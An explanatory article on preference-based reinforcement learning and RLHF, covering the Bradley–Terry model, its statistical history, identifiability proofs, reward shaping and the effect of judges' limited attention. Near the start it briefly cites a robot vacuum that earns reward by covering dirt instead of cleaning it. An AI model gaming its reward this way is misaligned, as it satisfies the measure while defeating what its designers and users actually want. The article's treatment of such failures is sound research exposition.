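# Inferring models of human preference from comparisons with reinforcement learning

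## How comparisons become a model of preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the *reward function* is the rule that sets this number. The rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or answering a letter well. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, people instead compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better, an algorithm finds a reward function that would account for their choices, and the agent trains on that function. When developers apply the method to language models, they usually call it *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It is part of *post-training*, the stage that follows a model's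 initial training on large amounts of text.

Hand-written reward functions go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt, and so can earn it by covering the dirt up. The survey also discusses a simulated cancer treatment whose designer wants to avoid the patient's death above all else. Taken literally, this requires an infinite penalty, which breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer has to pick a somewhat arbitrary finite number. A doctor who could not defend any particular number may still find it easy to say which of two courses of treatment went better.

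### Two clips, two answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose the task of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip because they could not see how to write a reward function for it. At each moment the robot receives an *observation*, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and responds with an *action*, the force to apply at each joint. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action. A *trajectory segment* is a second or two of observations and actions, in order, which a human judge sees as a short video clip. The judge watches two clips and picks the better one, which gives a *comparison*. The judge could also call the clips equally good, which Christiano and colleagues counted as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them, in which case they discarded the pair.

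The goal is to infer a *reward model* from the picks. Here, the reward model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a number. A clip's score is the sum of these numbers over its steps. Suppose the robot in clip A leaves the ground and turns most of the way over, and the clip's score is 3. In clip B, the robot hops and lands on its feet, and the score is 2.

The judge's answer, "A", doesn't show which part of the clip earned the preference, such as the push-off or the rotation. The fitting has to spread the credit over the steps by finding rewards that match the judge's choices across many pairs at once. The clips also begin wherever the robot happened to be, so a judge may favour one simply because the robot started it in a better position. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli avoided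 this problem by starting both runs from the same state, which is possible only where the experimenter can reset the robot at will.

With language models, the behaviour is text. The prompt takes the place of the observation, the whole response counts as one action, and the policy is the language model, which gives every possible response some probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The judge prefers the polite one. The reward model reads the prompt and a response and returns a single number, so there are no rewards to add up across steps, but the inference is otherwise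 the same.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A score of 3 against 2 ought to make clip A the favourite. How strong a favourite depends on how consistently people choose, and the usual way to turn scores into chances is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Here *R* is the summed reward of a clip, or the single score of a response, and the left-hand side is the chance that the judge prefers A to B. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 7.4, so the chance that the judge picks A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the chance is about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 103 and 102 also give 73%. This difference equals the *log odds* of the choice, which is the logarithm of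 the ratio between the chance of picking A and the chance of picking B.

Fitting runs the formula backwards. The judge's choices are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made:

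$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln P(\text{the judge's choice})$$

| Gap in score | Chance of picking the higher-scored option | Loss if the judge picks it | Loss if the judge picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Fitting changes the model more after a confident wrong prediction than after a confident right one. If the model gave A a 73% chance, fitting widens the gap between A's and B's scores in proportion to 0.27 when the judge picks A, and narrows it in proportion to 0.73 when the judge picks B. If many people judge the same pair, these adjustments balance when 73% of them pick A, so the size of the gap depends on how often people disagree. If everyone picked A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and whoever fits the model has to limit it by other means.

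Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This allows for mistakes, such as a tired judge pressing the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Under the plain formula, such mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. The change lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the chance at 95%, however large the gap.

The formula above can be derived from assumptions about how the judge chooses. In the derivation Zeng and colleagues set out, each time the judge looks at an option, they perceive its true reward plus a random error, and they pick whichever option seems higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve known as the Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice. Fitting a reward model this way therefore assumes that each option has one underlying value and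 that people's inconsistency is noise around it.

### Where reinforcement learning enters

Fitting the reward model is usually supervised learning. Each pair in the dataset has a label recording the judge's choice, and the algorithm adjusts the network to predict these labels. This involves no trial and error, so the role of reinforcement learning in the inference is not obvious.

One role of reinforcement learning is to produce the behaviour that people compare, so what the reward model can learn depends on what the policy has done so far. Christiano and colleagues had a robot practise while a judge compared clips of the practice, and they kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Early clips show the robot flailing about. From comparisons of these clips, the reward model can learn that leaving the ground is better than lying on it, but it can't learn anything about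 landing a flip, because no clip yet shows a landing.

The policy improves because reinforcement learning optimises the inferred reward. Once the reward model can score any step, the agent can practise for thousands of hours without a human watching. Refitting the reward model changes the reward, so Christiano and colleagues preferred algorithms that tolerate such changes. On physical robots, practice is scarce. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) still starts from the 2017 formulation, but rejects PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, because it needs too much experience for training in the real world.

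Some models of how judges choose also come from reinforcement learning. For example, a robot might gain height in one clip while tipping towards a fall, and gain less in another but keep its balance. The total reward over the clip may be higher for the tipping robot, but a judge who thinks about the next few seconds will favour the balanced one. Such a judge might have in mind the *action value*, which is the total reward expected after taking an action and then following the policy, or the *advantage*, which is how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each from methods that use direct feedback on actions instead of comparisons. TAMER treats a person's feedback as a measure of the action value under the best possible policy, while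 COACH treats it as a measure of the advantage under the current one. If the designer picks the wrong interpretation, the same feedback yields a different reward function.

Recent work also uses reinforcement learning to train the reward model itself. These *generative reward models* are language models that write an assessment of the responses before giving a verdict, and they can receive a reward when the verdict is correct.

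### Measuring what has no ruler

The statistical half of the method dates from the 1920s. The psychologist Louis Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure things like the excellence of handwriting, for which no physical scale exists. A person shown the same two specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one, so Thurstone used the proportion of judgements favouring each specimen to place them on a line with an arbitrary zero point. Two specimens lie close together on this line if 55% of judgements favour one over the other, and far apart if 99% do. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve, but Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the two give very similar results in practice. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have reached the Bradley–Terry formula first, in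 1929, while working on chess tournaments.

Bradley, who came to the problem through food, analyses a taste test in which people made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but nobody compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted model gives these two relative worths of 0.229 and 0.143 (a worth is the exponential of a score), and so predicts that people would prefer the third 62% of the time. A fitted scale is useful for training a machine because it can predict comparisons that nobody has made, and the machine will produce many clips that no judge ever sees.

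Bradley also shows how the model can mislead when judges disagree. In a small example from the 1952 work, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets. The first taster chose the pork from one diet in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven of ten. When their answers are pooled, the three diets look nearly equal, although neither taster judged them that way. Bradley's statistical test detected the disagreement because the records showed who had made each choice. In his long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well, but a few versions of a pork roast or a carbon paper vary much less than the text a language model might write.

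### Watching people, or asking them

The other half of the method, inferring a reward function for an agent that acts over time, grew out of work that used demonstrations rather than comparisons. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked what reward function would make a given course of behaviour optimal, a problem known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. They therefore needed extra rules of thumb to choose among the candidates.

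Demonstrations work well where competent behaviour is plentiful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, without having to ask the travellers anything, and improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%. But few people can demonstrate a backflip with a robot's body, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner that relies on demonstrations struggles to do better than its teacher. They also note that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A driver in a hurry might well want a self-driving car to be more careful than they are.

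A comparison is easier for a person to give than a demonstration, but it provides less information. One choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and it helps only if the agent has already done something worth preferring, whereas a single good demonstration shows the whole task. Developers of language models can use both. In the standard procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, they first train the model to imitate written demonstrations, then use comparisons to improve on what it learned from them.

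Swarm robotics pushed researchers towards comparisons. The aim there concerns the whole swarm, and nobody knows what each robot should do to achieve it. An expert therefore can't write a reward or demonstrate the behaviour, but can still tell a better swarm from a worse one. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour et al., 2011), the robot shows a candidate policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the algorithm estimates from the rankings how good any policy would be. The robot then uses the estimate to construct the next candidate. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) introduced a more careful way to choose candidates. With it, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small simulated problems, getting a car up a hill and treating cancer.

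Other researchers at about the same time used comparisons to infer different things. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run comes closer to it, and they estimated that policy directly. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, objected that numerical rewards are often arbitrary, made up because the algorithm needs them, and did not use them. Their method tries each available action in a given situation, has the outcomes compared, and trains classifiers to predict which action will lead to the preferred outcome.

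Wirth and colleagues point out that learning a numerical score, as Akrour's group did, lets the algorithm evaluate new behaviour without asking the expert again. But any error in the score carries over into everything the agent learns from it. In the 2017 work, researchers kept the score, replaced hand-made features with deep networks, and had people compare short clips instead of whole runs. This took roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments but less than ten times the human effort. Researchers next developed reward models for language models.

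The Bradley–Terry formula is still in general use, but there are exceptions. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, takes two videos together and predicts the preference directly, whereas a Bradley–Terry model scores each video alone and then compares the scores. On an evaluation with unfamiliar data, the change raised the model's score for ranking trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655. This large gain suggests that the Bradley–Terry formula, though convenient, can make rankings less accurate, at least for video.

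It is hard to check whether a reward model matches what people want, because nobody can look up the true answer and each method covers only part of the question. Proofs can establish what unlimited comparisons would determine if people chose exactly as the formula assumes, and how far wrong the result can be if they don't. Experimenters can also generate comparisons from a known reward function and see whether the method recovers it, which tests the algorithm without real judges. Studies of judges examine how people actually choose. For text, the usual measure is how often a reward model predicts comparisons it has not seen. Benchmarks do the same with fixed sets of pairs for which someone has decided the right answer. Both measures depend on the quality of the labels. Training a policy against the reward model is a harder test, because optimizing the policy's score exposes errors that an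 ordinary test set misses. Systems in use show what happens with real people and real requests, but so many other things have shaped those systems that it is difficult to isolate the reward model's effect.

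## Proofs about what comparisons can determine

Even if judges choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and compare every pair of clips often enough to reveal the exact probability of each choice, more than one reward function may fit those probabilities perfectly. A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Proofs about identifiability establish limits that apply to every algorithm, since real comparisons can't reveal more about the reward function than unlimited, ideal ones.

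### Rewards that fit the same choices

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each kind of data as a function, *f*, that turns a reward function into data. For comparisons, *f* returns the chance of each choice. If two reward functions give the same output, no amount of that data can tell them apart, and an algorithm may settle on either. A second function, *g*, stands for whatever the developer wants from the reward, usually the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

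$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, any two rewards that produce the same data must also produce the same policy.

For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so demonstrations by a perfect expert can't show whether the rewards have doubled. An agent that only needs the best policy doesn't need to know. Bradley–Terry comparisons can reveal the doubling because it changes how often the better clip is chosen. If the rewards of two clips differ by 1, doubling them raises the difference to 2 and the chance of picking the better clip from 73% to 88%.

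The proofs cover tasks with a finite number of situations, or *states*. A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the state that follows, and the reward may depend on all three. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, so later rewards count for less. The examples below use γ = 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges compare segments of every length, their choices determine the reward of every transition except those that can never occur. The proof compares each possible one-step segment with an empty segment, whose total reward is zero. The log odds of judges picking the one-step segment equal that step's reward, so if they pick it 73% of the time, the reward is about 1.

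In practice, experimenters don't show judges an empty clip, and the two clips usually have the same length. When the lengths match, adding the same number to the reward of every step changes both totals equally, so it doesn't affect which clip the judges choose. The added number does no harm in a task that never ends. But if a fall ends the run, adding 1 to every step encourages a robot to stay up, while subtracting 1 encourages it to fall over. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly how limits on clip length affect their result. Their proof also requires knowing how error-prone the judges are, because large rewards with careless judges could otherwise explain the same choices as small rewards with careful ones.

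### Whole runs and potential shaping

Judges sometimes compare whole runs from the beginning of the task, and this leaves more open. Ng, Harada and Russell described the relevant change to a reward function in 1999 and called it *potential shaping*. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, with zero for states that end the task. Then change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* as follows:

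$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At each step, the agent's reward rises by the potential of the state it enters and falls by the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run, these amounts cancel at every intermediate state, so the discounted total falls by Φ(start), the potential of the first state, whatever the agent does.

Suppose a robot can do a flip either by crouching and then leaping or by hopping and then spinning. Crouching earns no reward in itself but leads to a better landing. Let the potential be 2 for standing, 10 for crouching, and 0 for hopping and for having landed.

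| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing to crouching | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Crouching to landed | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Standing to hopping | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Hopping to landed | 5 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
| **Discounted total by crouching** | **9** | **7** |
| **Discounted total by hopping** | **8.5** | **6.5** |

Both totals fall by 2, so the gap stays at 0.5, and a judge who sees the whole runs picks the crouching one 62% of the time under either reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole runs determine the reward except for changes of this kind that use the same potential at every starting state, and any changes to the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach.

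For training, the freedom is harmless. Every policy's expected total falls by the same amount, so the best policy stays best and the ranking of imperfect policies doesn't change either. It does matter to anyone who reads the learned reward to find out what people value. The shaped reward suggests that people prize crouching and are indifferent to the leap, which is the opposite of the original. Shorter clips would settle it. Shown only the first step of each run, a judge with the original reward would pick the crouch 2% of the time, and a judge with the shaped reward 99% of the time. (Under the regret model of choice, in which judges go by how good each action was relative to the best available, even short clips would not help, because shaping leaves those differences unchanged.)

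### What mistakes reveal

Skalse and colleagues show that a judge who never makes a mistake reveals less than a Bradley–Terry judge does. A Bradley–Terry judge makes fewer errors when the gap between two clips is wider, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. A perfect judge always picks the better clip, so its choices reveal only the order.

The order of outcomes is not always enough to choose a policy. Suppose a one-step task offers a safe action, which leads to an outcome worth 4, and a risky action, which leads with equal chance to an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0. The risky action is worth 5 on average, so it is better. If the best outcome were worth 6 instead of 10, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the risky action would be worth only 3. A perfect judge's choices between outcomes fit both versions, so they can't show which action to take. A Bradley–Terry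 judge would prefer the best outcome to the safe one 99.8% of the time in the first version and 88% in the second.

In longer tasks, a perfect judge's comparisons can sometimes also reveal the sizes of rewards. In one example from the proofs, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, so taking the first twice ties with taking the second once, which fixes the ratio between the two rewards. Other environments contain no such ties. An experimenter could also ask the judge to compare gambles, such as an even chance of the best or worst outcome against the middle one for certain. The answers determine the reward up to its unit of measurement and potential shaping, a result that rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory.

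Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information from noisy judges is only as reliable as the assumption about their noise. The formula infers a larger gap in reward between two options when more of the judges agree on which is better. A spelling mistake that every judge notices would therefore produce a larger gap than a factual error that a third of them miss, even if they would all consider the factual error worse once they noticed it.

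### Using a reward in new surroundings

Developers may learn a reward in a simulator and then use it to train a robot in the real world, where the same action has different consequences. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong negative result about this kind of transfer when the reward is learned from demonstrations, or from any other data that depends on the reward only through action values. Such data determines the average reward of each action, but not the reward for each possible outcome.

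For example, suppose a simulated robot that steps onto a smooth patch slips half the time. One reward function gives 2 for staying upright and −2 for slipping, and another gives the reverse. Both average 0 for the step, so an expert would behave identically under either. On real ground, where the robot slips only 10% of the time, the step is worth 1.6 on average under the first reward and −1.6 under the second. In general, if the new surroundings change the chances of each outcome, then for any number, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average value in the new surroundings.

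Comparisons of segments largely avoid this problem, because a judge can see one clip in which the robot slips and another in which it stays upright. But they don't determine the reward for events that were impossible in the old surroundings. If cups can't break in the simulator, no clip shows a broken cup. The network will still output a number when the real robot breaks one, but that number depends on how the network generalises rather than on any judgement about broken cups.

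### Scores on different prompts

A language model's response is a single action, so there are no later steps between which reward could shift. What remains free is a constant, because comparisons identify only differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Judges normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the constant can be different for each prompt:

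$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *c*(*x*) any number that depends on the prompt alone. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 3 and 2 to two draft emails, and scores of 1 and −1 to two answers to a cooking question. The model would fit the judges' choices just as well with 10 added to both cooking scores. Those choices therefore can't determine whether the better email is a better response than the better cooking answer.

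The prompt corresponds to the starting state in the robot's task. In the theorem about whole runs, every starting state had the same potential because judges could compare runs that began in different places. Judges of text could in principle compare responses to different prompts, and comparing an email with a cooking answer would put the two on a common scale, but it is hard to say what the judge should be comparing.

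The free constant doesn't matter when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt or trains a policy by reinforcement learning, because it adds the same amount to every response to a given prompt. But the constant can differ between prompts, so a rule that keeps every response scoring above 2 might accept poor emails and reject good recipes. The average score may also rise only because the mix of prompts has changed. Developers can set the average score for each prompt to zero, but this adds no information about which prompt got the better answer.

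### When no score fits exactly

The results so far assume that judges follow the formula. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) instead ask when any set of scores could account for the comparisons. Their condition is that each response has a positive worth (the exponential of its score), and the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their worths. Odds must therefore multiply. If judges prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no scores fit, even though the majority preferences still rank A first, B second and C third.

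The way developers collect data can guarantee that scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues prove that they do if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two separate sources, drawn independently of each other. The score of a response is then

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where the top of the fraction is how often the response appears among winners and the bottom is how often it appears among losers. A response that makes up 20% of winners and 5% of losers scores ln 4, or about 1.4. Developers can arrange this by having a strong model write all the winners and a weak model write all the losers. The formula then fits perfectly, but the score measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which need not be what people prefer. Conversely, if someone writes each winner by editing the loser, the two are no longer independent, and the formula may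 fail.

When no scores fit, the usual procedure still returns some. To describe which ones, Pukdee and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If judges pick A with chance *p* and the model predicts *q*, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse. For a true chance of 60% and a prediction of 86%, it is about 0.2. Apart from a constant, the loss used in fitting equals the average divergence over all the pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the judges' true probabilities, and which model is closest depends on which pairs they saw.

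That dependence can reverse a ranking. The table shows scores fitted to unlimited comparisons of the three responses above, with different pairs included in the data.

| Choice | Judges | Fit to all three pairs equally | Fit without A against C | Fit without A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| B over C | 75% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| A over C | 60% | 70% | 86% | 60% |

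Fitted to all three pairs, the model ranks the responses correctly but gets every percentage wrong. Without the direct comparison of A and B, it matches the other two pairs exactly but ranks B above A, even though two thirds of judges would choose A. No number of further comparisons of those two pairs would correct the ranking.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data by adding small cycles, which raised the chances that A would be preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They balanced the cycles so that the nearest Bradley–Terry scores stayed the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did without the cycles. But the predicted chances were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 points without the cycles. The experiment confirms that fitting approaches the nearest model.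 That model had the original scores because the cycles were designed to cancel, and real disagreements between judges have no reason to cancel this way. Judges with several aims may not even state a preference, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to let them call two options incomparable.

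### Gaps, and links between comparisons

With limited data, the learned scores contain errors even if the formula is right. Pukdee and colleagues call the true gap between two responses' scores the *margin*. An error reverses the order of the two responses only if it is larger than the margin, so wide margins make ranking easier.

The other factor is *connectivity*, which describes how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Suppose the training pairs differ only in politeness. One candidate reward model rewards politeness alone, and another rewards politeness and accuracy. They agree on every training pair, so the data can't favour either, but they disagree whenever a test pair differs in accuracy. Connectivity takes the two candidate models for which this problem is worst:

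$$\lambda = \min_{r_1,\,r_2} \frac{\text{average squared disagreement on training pairs}}{\text{average squared disagreement on test pairs}}$$

In the example, λ is zero. Accuracy here means the share of test pairs that the learned scores put in the right order. For any gap *k*, the theory guarantees with high probability that

$$\text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \Pr(\text{true gap} \geq k) \;-\; \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

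where *C* shrinks as comparisons accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the reward model. Low connectivity can thus cancel the benefit of a large dataset.

Pukdee and colleagues ran synthetic tests on 16 items whose true scores came from a small neural network. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when comparisons were few, especially on the pairs that had been closest together. The advantage faded with more data. They also varied the losing responses from obviously bad to nearly as good as the winners. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. But high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and choosing losing responses to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

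They then used real preference data, taking 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They fitted a separate linear reward model to each dataset's pairs, on top of an unchanged language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four reward models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average gap in learned scores | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
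| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers many kinds of requests, which probably explains why the first two have low connectivity to the test. SHP leads to higher accuracy than both of them despite its narrower gaps, so connectivity seems to explain some differences in accuracy that the gaps don't. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and the test was drawn from the same kind of data as the most accurate one. HH-RLHF also has wider gaps and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but is no more accurate. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, labeled the test, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

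### Responses that few comparisons cover

A reward model can rank most responses correctly and still train a policy badly, because training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, and those scores may be wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this problem for reward models that score a response with a weighted sum of known features, where the weights are learned. They prove that the error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but they measure that error only along the differences in features that the comparisons contain. If no pair differs in some feature, the comparisons don't constrain its weight.

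When there is one prompt and every response has its own score, comparisons can determine the scores up to a single constant only if a chain of comparisons links all the responses. In Bradley's taste test, such a chain put the two versions that nobody compared directly on the same scale. If some responses aren't linked, each linked group has its own free constant, just as each prompt does.

A link that rests on very few comparisons is also risky. If a response wins its only comparison, its best-fitting score is as high as the fitting procedure allows, and a policy that chooses the top-scoring response will pick it. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy based on the ordinary fit falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

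They propose a pessimistic algorithm, which keeps all the sets of weights that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons instead of just one. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these sets gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. A response with one lucky win gets little credit, since many of the sets give it a low value. In the four-response case, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks towards zero as the data grows. The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of what the best policy would write, but they needn't cover every possible response.

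This calculation is impractical for a large neural network. As a related safeguard, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and the language model it started from. Zhu and colleagues regard this penalty as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data covers. The penalty also makes the scale of the scores matter. Doubling every score doesn't change which policy is best when there is no penalty, but with a penalty it has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength, which lets the policy move further from the starting model.

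The same mathematics can help choose which comparisons to collect next. Zhu and colleagues propose finding the two responses whose features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons have hardly tested, and asking a person to choose between them.

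## Proofs about what goes wrong when people choose differently

When judges split almost evenly between two responses, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses nearly equal scores. This is often right, but the judges may have missed the one flaw that makes a response bad, such as a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph of medical advice. Or half of them may love a response that the other half hate. The formula has no term for either case, and several groups have worked out what the usual fit does with these judgments.

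### Differences that judges miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds two quantities to the formula:

$$\text{log odds} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Δ is the true gap in reward, which a judge would see after taking in everything relevant. The *attention* β, which is zero or more, sets how strongly that gap affects the choice. The *default* η is a pull towards one response for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or its confident tone. Attention and the default can both differ from pair to pair. If the default is zero and attention is the same for every pair, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with every reward multiplied by the same number.

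The idea comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people put effort into a decision only while the benefit outweighs the effort. Xing presents the formula as a simplification motivated by this theory and does not derive it from the theory in general.

Suppose two summaries differ slightly in wording, with a true gap in quality of 0.4 and attention of 1. In another pair, one summary gives the wrong dose. The true gap is 4, but few judges check doses, so attention is 0.1. The log odds, which are the gap times attention, are 0.4 for both pairs, so judges pick the better summary about 60% of the time. In Xing's terms, the first pair is hard because the summaries are close, and the second is hard because the difference is hidden. A reward model fitted to these choices gives both pairs a gap of 0.4, so a policy trained on it gains as much from improving the wording as from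 correcting the dose.

### How the fit can reverse a ranking

Varying attention can also put responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. For instance, B and C might share a layout, so C's mistake stands out beside B, while A has a different structure and is hard to compare with either.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Judges' choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
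|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

Every majority is right, yet the fit ranks B above A.

We can detect this problem by adding up the log odds around a loop of responses. The earlier condition that odds must multiply means that every such sum must be zero. From A to B to C and back to A, the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit exactly. Xing found that votes on real chatbots also fail this test.

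Data can pass the test even when the judges are biased. Suppose judges choose as if tidy formatting added 1 to a response's reward. This bias cancels around every loop of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry scores fit the data perfectly, but they overrate tidy responses by 1 relative to untidy ones.

Xing shows that for small log odds, finding the closest Bradley–Terry model is nearly a least-squares problem. Take the smallest log odds as the unit, so that the three observed values are 1, 1 and 5. Fix C's score at 0, and call A's score *x* and B's score *y*. With all pairs equally common, the fit minimises

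$$(x - y - 1)^2 + (x - 1)^2 + (y - 5)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to *x* and *y* to zero gives

$$2x - y = 2, \qquad 2y - x = 4$$

and so *x* = 8/3 and *y* = 10/3. The scores of A, B and C are 8/3, 10/3 and 0. The fitted gaps are −2/3, 8/3 and 10/3, and each misses the observed value by 5/3, because the fit spreads the loop's total of 5 evenly over the three pairs. B's easy win over C pushes B up, A's narrow win over C holds A down, and together they outweigh the direct comparison of A with B.

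Least squares is only a rough approximation for the percentages in the table, because log odds of 2.0 are not small. Solving the Bradley–Terry equations exactly gives scores of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, with C at 0. The gap between A and B shrinks, but B still has the highest score.

### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

Unlimited labels would only make the three percentages more precise, and many different rewards fit the same percentages. Without defaults, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 would produce these percentages just as well as 2, 1 and 0 if attention were about 0.04 for both pairs that include A. With defaults, any rewards can produce them, even rewards in reverse order, because a default can make up the remaining difference. Xing concludes that neither a larger reward model nor a Bayesian prior can recover the true rewards from these choices without further assumptions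 about attention and defaults.

Even if an experimenter somehow knew the attention and could rule out defaults, hidden differences would be expensive to detect. Suppose one of two responses is better by a known amount δ, and the task is to find out which. To keep the chance of error at or below α, any method needs at least this many labels:

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\,\delta^2}$$

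For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 4 labels when attention is 1, 324 when it is 0.1, and 32,400 when it is 0.01. The bound is proportional to 1/(attention² × gap²), so dividing attention by ten multiplies it by a hundred, and no number of labels is enough when attention is zero.

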